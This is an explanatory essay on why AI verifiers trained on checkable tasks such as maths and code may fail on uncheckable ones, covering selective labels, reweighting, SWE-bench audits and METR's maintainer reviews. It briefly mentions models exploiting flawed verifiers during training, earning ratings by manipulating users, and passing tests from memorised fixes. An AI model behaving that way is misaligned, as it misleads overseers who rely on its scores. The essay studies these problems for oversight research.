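# How checkable and uncheckable reasoning tasks differ, and what the difference does to AI verifiers

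## What makes a reasoning task checkable

In machine learning, a verifier is a model that scores whether an answer, or the reasoning behind it, is right. Developers train most verifiers on mathematics and computer code because they can easily check answers in those fields. Overseers, the people or systems that decide whether to accept an AI's output, face a wider range of questions, such as whether an answer to an olympiad problem is right, whether a finding in psychology holds, whether a government should set a carbon price at a particular level, and whether an AI model is safe to deploy.

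The overseer can check a short olympiad answer in a second by comparing it with the organizers' key, which the problem-setters prepared before the contest. If the contest asks for a full proof, somebody has to read and grade it, because bad reasoning can still lead to a right answer. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), a suite of olympiad benchmarks, therefore tests short answers and proofs separately.

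The overseer can check the psychology finding by comparing the published effect with the effect another team finds when it repeats the study on new participants. That repeat may be years away, someone has to fund it, and a single failure to find the effect may be due to chance. Until then, the overseer can judge the finding only from the original paper, its statistics and any related studies.

Choosing a carbon price depends partly on forecasts of how far emissions will fall and what households will pay. Some years later, an overseer could compare those forecasts with the recorded figures, but not with what would have happened in the same country and years under a different price. The choice also depends on how much a cost today should weigh against harm to people decades from now and who should bear that cost, questions that emissions records can't answer.

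The direct way to check a developer's prediction about a model is to compare it with what the model does after deployment, but the overseer needs the answer before then. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can safely place an advanced AI where it could do serious harm and watch what happens. Researchers instead study proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what they want to know, such as a score on a test of honesty. The paper counts reaching a verdict from these proxies among "hard-to-supervise" tasks, which lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

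### Ground truth and degrees of checkability

A reasoning task is checkable if the overseer can compare its answer with ground truth when the overseer needs the judgement, and uncheckable otherwise. Ground truth is an accepted correct answer, fixed independently of the judge being tested. An answer key qualifies because the problem-setters wrote it without regard to any verifier, but a panel's approval of an essay does not qualify if the panel is the judge being tested. An uncheckable task can still have a correct answer. For example, a psychological effect is either real or not, but a clinic may have nothing to compare the claim with when it must decide whether to build a treatment on it.

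Tasks vary in how easy they are to check. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists five properties that make a task easy to verify: everyone agrees what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely reflects the solution's quality, and solutions can be ranked, not just passed or failed. A task may have some of these properties and lack others. In Wei's example, anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a sentence, but learning whether it is good for people would take years.

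Wei also observes that people can make a task more checkable by doing work in advance. Reading a stranger's program for errors is tedious, but running thorough tests is quick if somebody has already written them. Such preparation matters most where checking is otherwise no easier than solving. According to *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), checking an answer to some tasks takes essentially the same knowledge as finding it. For example, to confirm a half-remembered date, one has to know the date or look it up.

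Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, gives a formal version of part of this. Let X be the prompt and Y the right output. Write H(Y) for the uncertainty about the output before anyone sees the prompt, and I(X;Y) for the part of that uncertainty which the prompt removes. The ratio R* = I(X;Y)/H(Y) is then a ceiling on how reliable any text-generating model can be at the task. Majumdar splits the shortfall in two:

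1 − R* = δ<sub>r</sub> + δ<sub>u</sub>

The term δ<sub>r</sub> is uncertainty from missing context that somebody could supply, such as a database entry or the user's actual requirements, while δ<sub>u</sub> is uncertainty from matters of taste or judgement that have no fixed value. Formal proofs and arithmetic have neither, so Majumdar calls them fully verifiable. Medical diagnosis has only δ<sub>r</sub>, since more tests would settle it, so it is "ideally verifiable". Creative writing and open-ended advice have some δ<sub>u</sub>, so they are unverifiable however much context one adds. The carbon price presumably belongs with open-ended advice under this scheme.

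The scheme usefully separates questions that more information would settle from questions that it would not, but it does not account for when that information becomes available. A diagnosis may be ideally verifiable, yet a doctor who must treat the patient tonight, before the laboratory opens, faces an uncheckable task.

Checkability also depends on who is checking, since a program can work line by line through a proof that specialists struggle to read. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a claimed solution to a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI released it both as a written proof and as a formalization in Lean, a language in which a program can confirm every inference. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, a swarm of agents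 found the proof in 88 hours, and an AI model took another 17 to formalize it. Two weeks after the release, the mathematicians in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the 166-page manuscript was correct but found it very hard to learn from. Lean confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so a person still has to judge whether that statement is the problem mathematicians had been asking about.

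A task can be partly checkable. A program can compare a revenue figure in a press release with the company's filings, but the overseer may still not know whether the release misleads. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) uses "executable" only for features that a deterministic procedure can certify, after reviewers objected that "checkable via code" is not the same as verifiable.

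### Where a verifier's labels come from

"Checker" is a clearer name than "verifier" for a program that compares an answer with a key, though many papers call such programs verifiers. A checker has the key, while a verifier is useful because, once trained, it can score an answer without knowing the ground truth. The verifier is usually a language model. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained theirs to output "correct" or "incorrect" after each step of a solution. To learn this, a verifier needs many solutions or steps that a person or program has already labeled.

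The simplest source of checkability is an answer key. A program can require an exact match with the key, or it can count 1/2 and 0.5 as equal. For free-text answers, a language model can read the question, the key and the proposed answer and reply yes or no. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses all three methods, each for a different set of questions. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to compare free-form answers with the key across many fields. The model makes matching more flexible, but it still needs a reference answer.

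For code, the correctness label usually comes from unit tests, short programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. Code that passes every test is labeled correct, even if it would fail on an untested input. Mathematics has formal proof checkers such as Lean and Isabelle, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists alongside unit tests as standard automatic checks. A proof checker needs no answer key, but someone has to write both the claim and the proof in the checker's formal language.

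None of this yields a label for a single step of ordinary written reasoning, but developers can pay people to label steps. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), annotators marked each step of model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral, producing 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 mathematics problems. In the earlier study by Uesato and colleagues, annotators could see the reference solution and looked for the first major mistake.

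*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses rollouts instead of human annotators to label the steps of a solution. A language model is given the solution up to a given step and completes it N times (eight in the experiments). A program then counts how many completions end in the answer in the key. The soft label is that count divided by N. The hard label is 1 if at least one completion reaches the answer and 0 if none does. Nobody has to read the step, but the method requires a known final answer.

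*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes another automatic method, which is to ask a strong language model to act as a critic and find the bad step. In principle, a critic can work without an answer key. But when Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used one in *VersaPRM* to label reasoning in fields such as law and biology, they still gave it the right answer.

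### One solution, scored two ways

A problem from Uesato and colleagues shows how much the choice of label matters. Tyrion changes his face mask twice each time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use every two days? A model's solution is roughly as follows.

1. He goes out 3 times a day and changes his mask 2 times each time, so he uses 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day.
2. He "goes out 6 face masks every day", and a day contains 2 days, which gives 6 × 2 = 12.
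3. Final answer: 12.

A three-step solution can reach the right answer, 12, even though its second step is nonsense. An outcome reward model (ORM) is a verifier that scores a whole solution and learns from whether the final answer was right, so its training data would label this solution correct. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step. Under the annotation rule of Uesato and colleagues, everything from the first major mistake onwards counts as incorrect, so a PRM's training data would label the three steps correct, incorrect, incorrect. Rollouts, which complete the solution from a given step, could well disagree with the annotators. If seven of eight completions from step 2 still reach 12, the soft label for that step is 0.875 and the hard label is 1. A rollout label measures whether a step is a good starting point for reaching the answer in the key, which is close to, but not the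 same as, whether the step is true.

Ranking whole solutions with a PRM requires reducing the step scores to one number. Suppose a PRM gives three steps scores of 0.95, 0.10 and 0.60. Lightman and colleagues multiply the scores, which gives 0.057. Wang and colleagues take the lowest, 0.10. Zeng and colleagues also consider the average, 0.55, and the last score, 0.60, which would make this solution look passable.

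Developers normally use a held-out test to find out whether a trained verifier works on new problems. They test it on labelled examples that come from the same source as the training data but were not used in training. Lightman and colleagues held out 500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems with known answers. For each problem, a model wrote many solutions, the verifier scored them, and a program compared the final answer of the highest-scoring solution with the answer key. They graded the verifier by the share of these answers that were correct. The test needs an answer key, just as training needed labels, so nobody can run it on a task without ground truth.

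### The selected sample

The first of two reasons for caution about such verifiers is that labeled tasks are a selected sample of the tasks overseers face. A label requires a known answer, a specification precise enough to turn into tests or a formal statement, or a step that an annotator can confidently call right or wrong. Questions that offer none of these mostly stay out of both the training data and the held-out test, a situation statisticians call selective labels. Some of the selection is deliberate. *Good Benchmarks* (2026) requires builders to reject any task with subjective grading, and its first rule is that a program must be able to separate right solutions from wrong ones almost without error.

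A selected sample can still be a good one. Developers would lose very little by training a verifier only on the problems from a textbook's odd-numbered pages. Problems with answer keys, however, are selected for features that change how the reasoning works. A problem can have an answer key because its premises are fixed, its terms have agreed meanings and nothing that happens later can alter the result. The same features let a grader judge each step from what is on the page. Nobody disputes a word problem's premise that Tyrion goes out three times a day. But an economist may accept every inference in an argument for a carbon price and reject its premise about what we owe to future generations. A psychology paper may contain no false step and still report an effect that doesn't appear in the next sample.

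Uesato and colleagues expect good outcomes and sound reasoning to coincide more often in mathematics than elsewhere, because a wrong step in mathematics usually leads to a wrong answer. When the outcome is user satisfaction, by contrast, a system may well earn higher ratings by manipulating its users. Lightman and colleagues do not expect easy-to-check answers to remain the norm in more complex domains.

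A verifier trained on algebra may still work on a policy memo, because it may have learned to detect contradictions and unsupported leaps, which are faults in any kind of reasoning. The dispute is over how much of the judging these general skills cover, and testing the verifier on held-out examples from the same labelled source as its training data cannot settle it.

The dispute matters in practice because developers already use verifiers and model judges where no checker exists. Some use them to provide training rewards. A model produces many answers, the verifier scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a verifier for written proofs that supplies the reward for the model writing them. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, survey the spread of learned rewards to open-ended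 questions and complex agent tasks, and warn that the scores there remain proxies for the real objective. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) uses a small amount of specialists' time to build a reward for rewriting search queries, in a field where only specialists can tell a good rewrite from a poor one. If a verifier keeps making the same kind of error, this training pushes the model towards whatever the verifier wrongly approves.

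The other use of verifiers is to review work. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) covers verifiers that judge AI agents' work against written criteria, and describes how to derive from those criteria the kinds of checks a verifier must be able to make. Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the safety research on their successors, until they assemble the evidence on whether the next model is fit for release. A verifier reviewing that evidence would have to judge, without an answer key, whether the model is safe to deploy.

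## How tasks come to have known answers

Most questions people reason about never get an answer key. Teams that build labelled datasets start with many questions and discard those they cannot grade, for much the same reasons in every field.

A dataset builder first looks for questions with a single short answer that a program can match against a key. Grading also has to be cheap, so a finding in psychology rarely enters a dataset unless somebody has already paid to repeat the study. The answer must be available when the builder assembles the dataset, which excludes forecasts about next year. The builder may then ask several experts and drop any question they disagree on. Reviewers also remove questions that a reasonable person could read in two ways.

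GPQA Diamond contains difficult multiple-choice science questions that expert validators answered correctly. When a validator picks a different answer from the question's writer, the writer may have made a mistake or worded the question badly, and dropping the question makes the test more reliable. But experts also disagree when their field hasn't settled the matter, and the same rule drops those questions too. The set can therefore be an excellent test of settled science but measure almost nothing about how well anyone judges questions that are still open.

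OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the two rounds of filtering behind SWE-bench Verified, a test of whether AI models can repair real software. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, took issues (reports of bugs or missing features) from 12 open-source Python projects. It used only issues that developers had already resolved, which excluded any they had argued over and never closed. It paired each issue with the pull request, or proposed set of code changes, that resolved it. Some of the tests for each issue fail on the old code and pass once someone fixes the issue. Others pass both before and after, and catch fixes that break something else. A model sees the issue and the old code but not the tests, and succeeds only if its code passes all of them.

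In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these problems, with three judging each one independently. They looked for ambiguous descriptions, tests that would reject a correct fix, and tests that could fail for irrelevant reasons such as the operating system. The review left 500 problems, fewer than a third. According to *SWE-bench Verified*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, Epoch runs its evaluations on only the 484 of them that it has validated on its own infrastructure.

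### Flaws that the filters missed

Even after all this, many of the answer keys were bad. OpenAI had at least six engineers re-examine each of 138 of the 500 problems, those that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that accepts only one way of writing the fix. In one issue, the task is to make a diagram-drawing tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name doesn't appear in the issue, so a correct fix that uses another name fails before any test can run. In another 18.8%, the tests check for behavior that the description doesn't specify. For example, one pull request had fixed three bugs in a mathematical function, but the problem description covers only one of them. Models often fixed that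 bug correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

A model can still pass such tests if it has seen the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, it recalled a parameter from the software's release notes. The tests required that parameter, but the problem description did not. A "correct" label on a problem like this may reflect memory more than reasoning.

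The 59.4% figure doesn't describe the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems on which a model had struggled, and bad tests are one reason models struggle. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, so at least 16% of the 500 are flawed, and the other 362 weren't audited. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken.

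### Missing at random, missing not at random, and overlap

Even if every answer key were perfect, the tasks with keys would still be a selected sample. Statisticians treat this as a missing-data problem, and much of their work on it concerns courts and hospitals. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) uses the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if a judge releases that defendant. A model trained on these outcomes estimates the reoffending rate among released defendants, which may differ from the rate if all defendants were released.

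The same notation works for verifiers. Let S = 1 if a task has a key and S = 0 if it does not. Let X be the task's recorded features, such as field, length and format. Let C = 1 if the verifier judges the task correctly. Developers can observe C only where S = 1, but an overseer wants to know how often C = 1 across all tasks.

Labels are missing at random if

P(C = 1 | X, S = 1) = P(C = 1 | X, S = 0)

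This means that among tasks with the same recorded features, the verifier is right equally often on tasks with and without a key. The name is a little misleading, because keys can be far more common for some kinds of task than for others. The recorded features only have to account for any link between having a key and being easy to judge.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 tasks, 300 have answer keys. The verifier is right on 270 of those 300, so its measured accuracy is 90%. The tasks divide as follows.

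| Kind of task | Tasks | Tasks with keys | Verifier right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations | 400 | 240 | 228 | 95% |
| Arguments | 600 | 60 | 42 | 70% |

Calculations make up 80% of the tasks with keys but only 40% of all the tasks, so the 90% figure is too high. Reweighting corrects this by counting each keyed task 1/P(S = 1 | X) times. Each calculation counts 400/240 = 1.67 times, and each argument counts 600/60 = 10 times. The estimate falls to 80%, which is (228 × 1.67 + 42 × 10)/1,000.

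Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, extend the method to a model that will also be used in a new setting. They add a second weight for how much more common each kind of case is in the new setting than in the old one. They tested a refined version on intensive-care records from several American hospitals, simulating the patients' outcomes so that they knew the model's true error. Their estimates had the least bias at all three hospitals whose patients differed from those at the training hospital. Methods that corrected for only one of the two problems could be very inaccurate.

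Labels are missing not at random if the equation fails. For example, the builders may have written keys for the 60 most clearly worded arguments, and X doesn't record clarity. The verifier's 70% on those arguments would then probably overstate its accuracy on the other 540, and weighting by field, length and format wouldn't fix it. Ulichney and Coston note that researchers can't directly test whether labels are missing at random using the observed data. When they simulated a hidden factor that affected both the labelling and the outcome, every method they tried, including their own, became more biased as the factor grew stronger.

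A hidden factor can make a model's rankings worse than chance, as well as inflate its score. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three models to read electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The training patients had all undergone an invasive heart test, and the models learned to predict which of them would then receive a stent or bypass. On patients who had the test, the models scored between 0.740 and 0.770 on AUROC, a measure of ranking on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For untested patients, the researchers compared the models' predictions with serious cardiac events over the next 30 days. AUROC fell to between 0.381 and 0.478, which means the models tended to rank patients who had these events below patients who did not.

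Schubert and colleagues' explanation is that doctors test patients with normal-looking recordings only when something else worries them, such as symptoms or a blood result. Among tested patients, a normal recording can therefore be associated with disease. The outcome also differed between the two groups, which may account for some of the drop, but they got the same reversal in a simulation that used one outcome throughout. Reweighting on the model's inputs alone did not prevent the reversal, but reweighting by the true chance of being tested did, because that chance depended on information the model wasn't given.

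The same thing could happen to a verifier. Suppose research teams repeat a study with strong-looking statistics mainly when they have heard private doubts about it. Strong statistics would then predict failure among the repeated studies, and a verifier trained on the results might learn to treat them as a sign of failure in all studies.

Reweighting also needs overlap, meaning that every kind of case in the target population also occurs among the labelled cases. If none of the 600 arguments had a key, their weight would be 600/0, which is undefined. Keys for another thousand calculations would not help, because there would still be no keyed arguments to weight. If only one argument had a key, its weight would be 600, and the estimate for all the arguments would be 0% or 100%, depending on that one task.

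De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that overlap is rarely a reasonable assumption under selective labels. In New Hampshire, for example, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release, so the records may contain no outcomes for them. A model's predictions for such people are extrapolations, which can still be accurate. When Ulichney and Coston removed labels from one end of a simulated population, several methods stayed unbiased, presumably because the pattern in the rest of the data continued there. But relying on extrapolation requires a reason to expect the pattern to continue, and that reason can't come from the labelled data.

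The two conditions are also hard to meet together. If X records only that a task is written in English, overlap is easy to satisfy, but it is implausible that English tasks with keys resemble those without them. Adding the field, the type of evidence, the amount of dispute and the values at stake to X makes missing at random more believable, but leaves many of the overseer's tasks without a labelled counterpart.

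As a partial remedy, De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using experts' prediction as the label for kinds of cases on which experts almost always make the same decision. They tried this on calls to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, where staff decide which reports to investigate. In a partly simulated version, staff were right to dismiss the calls they dismissed confidently. A model trained only on investigated calls did poorly once the test included the dismissed ones, and its score on the investigated calls did not reveal the problem. On the real data, the remedy made little difference to the scores, probably because staff dismissed few calls with such confidence. For verifiers, the remedy would add tasks on which experts firmly agree but whose answers nobody has checked, though it would not help with questions that divide experts.

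### Worst-case bounds

An overseer who is unwilling to assume anything about the tasks without keys can still calculate a range. The verifier was right on 270 of the 1,000 tasks. If it is wrong on all 700 of the others, its overall accuracy is 27%. If it is right on all of them, its accuracy is 970/1,000, or 97%. In general, if a share p of the tasks have keys and the verifier is right on a share a of those, then

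p × a ≤ overall accuracy ≤ p × a + (1 − p)

The width of the range is 1 − p, the share of tasks without keys, so a larger study with the same share of keys gives an equally wide range. For an overseer who cares only about the 700 tasks without keys, the range is 0% to 100%.

The approach goes back to the economist Charles Manski. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, use it to study the trade-off between fairness and accuracy in algorithms for decisions such as bail and credit. If labels are missing at random and there is overlap, the data determine a single trade-off curve. Without any assumption about how the labels were selected, the data determine only a set of possible curves. Even then, Liu and colleagues can in some cases construct an alternative algorithm that is more accurate for both groups and no less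 fair, whatever the missing labels turn out to be.

Assumptions narrow the range, and writing them down lets people argue about them. If the verifier is right on at least half of the tasks without keys, and does no better on them than on the tasks with keys, its overall accuracy is between 62% and 90%. The first assumption may be wrong, because a model can do worse than chance outside its labelled sample, as the heart models show. Alternatively, suppose all 300 keys are for the 400 calculations, and keys are missing at random among the calculations. The verifier should then be right on about 360 calculations, but its accuracy on the 600 arguments is still unknown, so the range is 36% to 96%.

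The same arithmetic applies to OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified. The audit found 82 flawed problems and did not cover 362 others, so between 16% and 89% of the benchmark is flawed. The top of that range is hard to believe, since o3 consistently solved the problems outside the audit, and their tests evidently accept some solutions. But tests that are too lenient would also produce consistent passes, and an audit that examines only failures is unlikely to find them.

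### Unknown, disputed and non-existent answers

These bounds depend on the verifier being either right or wrong on each of the 700 tasks, so each task must have a correct answer. Some tasks lack an answer key because nobody knows the answer yet, and others because people dispute the answer or the question has no single answer.

The simplest case is an unknown answer, one that exists but that nobody knows. More time or money may reveal it, but sometimes nothing can. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied 2,497 patients who were unresponsive after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, doctors had withdrawn or limited life support, or another fatal complication had intervened, so nobody can observe whether they would have woken up with continued treatment. Three to five experts estimated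 each of these patients' chances. Shen and colleagues treat the estimates as informed opinion, not ground truth.

They then compared models on both groups of patients. A model trained only on known outcomes and a model pulled strongly towards the experts' estimates ranked the patients with known outcomes almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.882 and 0.884. For the patients with unknown outcomes, the first model's predicted probabilities differed from the experts' estimates by 0.41 on average and the second model's by 0.05. This closer agreement came with much less accurate probabilities for the patients with known outcomes. Nobody can say which model is closer to the truth for the patients with unknown outcomes, but a test of ranking on known cases would not have revealed how much the models differ there.

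An answer is disputed when qualified people disagree about it. They may disagree because one side has its facts wrong, in which case there is a correct answer and the bounds apply. They may also be applying different standards, and then accuracy is undefined until someone chooses a standard. A builder can create an answer key by majority vote, but matching that key only shows that a verifier can predict the vote.

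Other questions, such as the best carbon price, have no single correct answer until somebody chooses which values to apply. Software issues can have the same problem. Many issue descriptions in the original SWE-bench had several valid readings, but the tests accepted only one, so these tasks had an answer key but no unique right answer. Tasks with no single correct answer don't belong in the bounds. If 100 of the 700 are like this, the range becomes 270 to 870 out of 900, or 30% to 97%. For the 100 excluded tasks, an overseer would want to know whether the verifier detects that the question is underspecified, which a score of right or wrong can't measure.

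### Two standards for the same code

An answer key may also measure less than the overseer wants to know. METR's 2025 *Research Update* reported on an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet that attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time. Staff at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed 15 of the agent's pull requests and judged that none was ready to merge into the project's main code. Even those that passed the tests needed an estimated 26 minutes of human work on average, mostly because their own tests, documentation or formatting were inadequate. METR warned that it had picked issues with many good tests, which may be more clearly scoped than ordinary ones.

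The second study, in March 2026, was larger, and its reviewers were maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project. METR recruited four from three projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 pull requests written by five AI models for 95 issues, and decided whether they would accept each one or ask for changes. METR also included 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had merged years before, and did not tell the maintainers which pull requests came from an AI. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes.

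METR used that 68% as a baseline because it reflects how much maintainers' decisions vary. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's attempts, the model scores 34/68, or 50%. With this adjustment, acceptance averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automatic test score (standard error 2.7). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI pull requests that pass the tests, even after allowing for noise. Some of the rejected code was untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but some broke other code or failed to fix the issue.

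The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work, so METR does not claim that the models are incapable of passing review. Better prompting might fix many of the faults. The maintainers reviewed fixes for old issues without their usual automatic checks, and may have recognised some of the human fixes. The study covers part of one benchmark and one way of running the agents, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR found only weak evidence that acceptance rates are improving more slowly than test scores.

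METR was also missing data, because its main analysis sent maintainers only the pull requests that had passed the tests and counted the rest as rejected. To check this assumption, it used separate reviews of 31 failing patches covering 27 issues, and found one issue where the tests had rejected a valid fix. But METR did not choose those patches at random, and OpenAI's audit found many problems whose tests can reject correct work. If maintainers would have accepted more of the failing patches, the true gap is smaller than 24 points.

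The gap in the study is between test results and maintainers' decisions on the same tasks. Every task had an answer key, so the gap can't show how a verifier would do on tasks without one. A verifier that reproduced the test results perfectly would score perfectly on held-out tasks labeled the same way, yet it would still approve pull requests that passed the tests but that maintainers rejected. Reweighting the data can't fix this, because the labels record only whether the code passed the tests, and maintainers were judging more than that.

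### When selection is harmless

Every benchmark is a selected sample, and people routinely draw sensible conclusions from selected samples. Driving examiners, for example, judge drivers on roads that weren't chosen at random from the whole country. A critic who says a verifier's record is misleading therefore needs more evidence than the fact that somebody chose the tasks.

Testing a verifier only on tasks with answer keys does no harm if the reason a task has a key is unrelated to whether the verifier gets it right, as with problems from a textbook's odd-numbered pages. It does little harm if the recorded features explain the relation and tasks with and without keys overlap in those features, because reweighting then works. It also does no harm if the overseer's own tasks come from the same source and pass the same filters as the test tasks, as they can when a company uses a verifier to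 mark short-answer algebra.

Researchers can also check for some kinds of harm. METR's three projects were a convenience sample, since METR found the maintainers by emailing strangers. But all 500 problems had automatic test results, so METR could compare the models' pass rates on its 95 problems with those on the full set. The rates were very similar, so the sample seems fair for measuring pass rates. METR could not make the same comparison for maintainers' decisions, which exist only for the sample, and the adjusted gap ranged from 18 points in one project to 43 in another.

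The direction of the bias isn't obvious either. Removing ambiguous and disputed questions probably makes the remaining ones easier to judge. But benchmark builders also look for hard questions, because a test that every model passes can't be used to rank them. For a verifier that does well on olympiad problems, many everyday uncheckable tasks might be easier, for example if they contain a plain contradiction.

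The most direct way to find out how accurate a verifier is on tasks that usually lack answer keys is to select tasks at random. An overseer could draw them from the tasks it actually faces and pay for an answer to each, however expensive. Another approach uses differences between the people who select. Researchers who study bail compare strict judges with lenient ones, because lenient judges release defendants whom strict judges would have detained, and the researchers can then see what those defendants do. Similarly, some dataset builders write keys for tasks that most would reject as too messy, and a verifier's accuracy on those tasks is better evidence about messy tasks in general than its accuracy on clean ones. Both methods work only for questions that effort can settle, which excludes disputes about values.

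## Chains of proof and bodies of evidence

Answer keys are common where people prove or calculate their conclusions and rarer where they weigh evidence. A mistake affects the two kinds of argument differently.

A reader can check each step of a proof separately, by taking the earlier steps as given and asking whether the new one follows. A 20-step proof fails if any step doesn't follow. If each step is right with probability 0.99, given that the earlier ones are right, then all 20 are right with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. For 100 steps, the probability is about 0.37. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) points out that under a constant error rate the position of the first error follows a geometric distribution. At an error rate of 1% per step, the first error comes at step 100 on average.

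Suppose a town lowers the speed limit on its main road to 20 miles an hour, and an analyst argues that this reduced injuries. Injuries fell from 40 to 28 in the first year, cameras recorded slower traffic, and injuries on similar roads nearby barely changed. In a survey that few people answered, residents said the road felt safer. The survey is poor evidence, but the argument is about as strong without it. The items support the conclusion together, so a weak one may do little harm to the argument.

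The difference is one of degree. Mathematicians often repair a bad step in a proof, and some evidence-based arguments depend entirely on one measurement. But a verifier trained only on proofs and calculations has mostly seen arguments in which every step matters.

### Toulmin's model and defeasible reasoning

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin proposed a model of argument that fits both chains of proof and bodies of evidence. A claim rests on grounds, which are the facts offered for it. A warrant is the principle that connects the grounds to the claim. A qualifier indicates how firmly the claim holds, and a rebuttal consists of the circumstances in which the claim would not hold.

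| Part | Speed-limit argument | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The new limit reduced injuries | The sum of two odd numbers is even |
| Grounds | Injury records, camera readings, figures from similar roads | The numbers have the form 2a + 1 and 2b + 1 |
| Warrant | When injuries fall on one road but not on similar ones, something that changed on that road is usually the cause | The rules of algebra |
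| Qualifier | Probably | None |
| Rebuttal | Unless traffic moved to other roads | None |

The speed-limit argument is defeasible, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* defines as rationally compelling but not deductively valid. Its premises can all be true and its conclusion false. Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* gives perception as a simple example. Someone who believes a wall is grey because it looks grey has a good reason, even though perception can mislead.

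In deductive logic, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows if you add more. Logicians call this monotonicity, and defeasible reasoning lacks it. One new fact could undo the analyst's conclusion even if every fact in the report stayed true. Pollock distinguished two ways this can happen. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite, such as hospital records showing that injuries on the road rose. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion in this case. For example, if a bypass opened that year and took half the traffic, injuries did fall, but the fall is little evidence of the speed limit's effect.

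The analyst can't turn the argument into a proof by adding every exception as a premise, because the full list would be unmanageable and would have to include exceptions that nobody has met or can yet imagine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about scientific laws that hold only under normal conditions.

A complete proof contains everything needed to check it, but the speed-limit argument may never mention the bypass, the most important fact for judging it. A verifier could therefore score every sentence correctly and still approve a bad argument, unless it also looked for facts the analyst had left out.

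There is also no agreed formula for combining defeasible support. Pollock (2001), in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, looked for a way to calculate how justified a conclusion is when several arguments of different strengths support it and others support defeaters. The encyclopedia's article covers only generalizations that hold in normal cases, and describes the formal study of scientific induction and inference to the best explanation as still rudimentary.

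### What each aggregation rule assumes

A PRM needs a formula like this to combine its step scores. The usual ones are the product, the minimum, the last step's score and the average. Invented scores for a flawed proof and for the speed-limit argument show how these formulas differ.

The proof claims to solve x² = 3x.

1. Start from x² = 3x. (0.99)
2. Divide both sides by x, which gives x = 3. (0.05)
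3. Check that 3² and 3 × 3 are both 9. (0.99)
4. So 3 is the only solution. (0.97)

Step 2 is wrong because x might be 0, which is also a solution. Step 4 gets a high score because it follows from step 2.

For the speed-limit argument, the verifier gives 0.95 to both the injury records and the camera readings, 0.90 to the comparison with similar roads, 0.30 to the survey, and 0.85 to the conclusion that the limit probably reduced injuries.

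| Rule | Flawed proof | Speed-limit argument |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Minimum | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Last step | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.79 |

The product and the minimum are correctly low for the proof, but they are also low for the speed-limit argument because of a survey it hardly needs. The average is nearly the same for the worthless proof and the reasonable argument.

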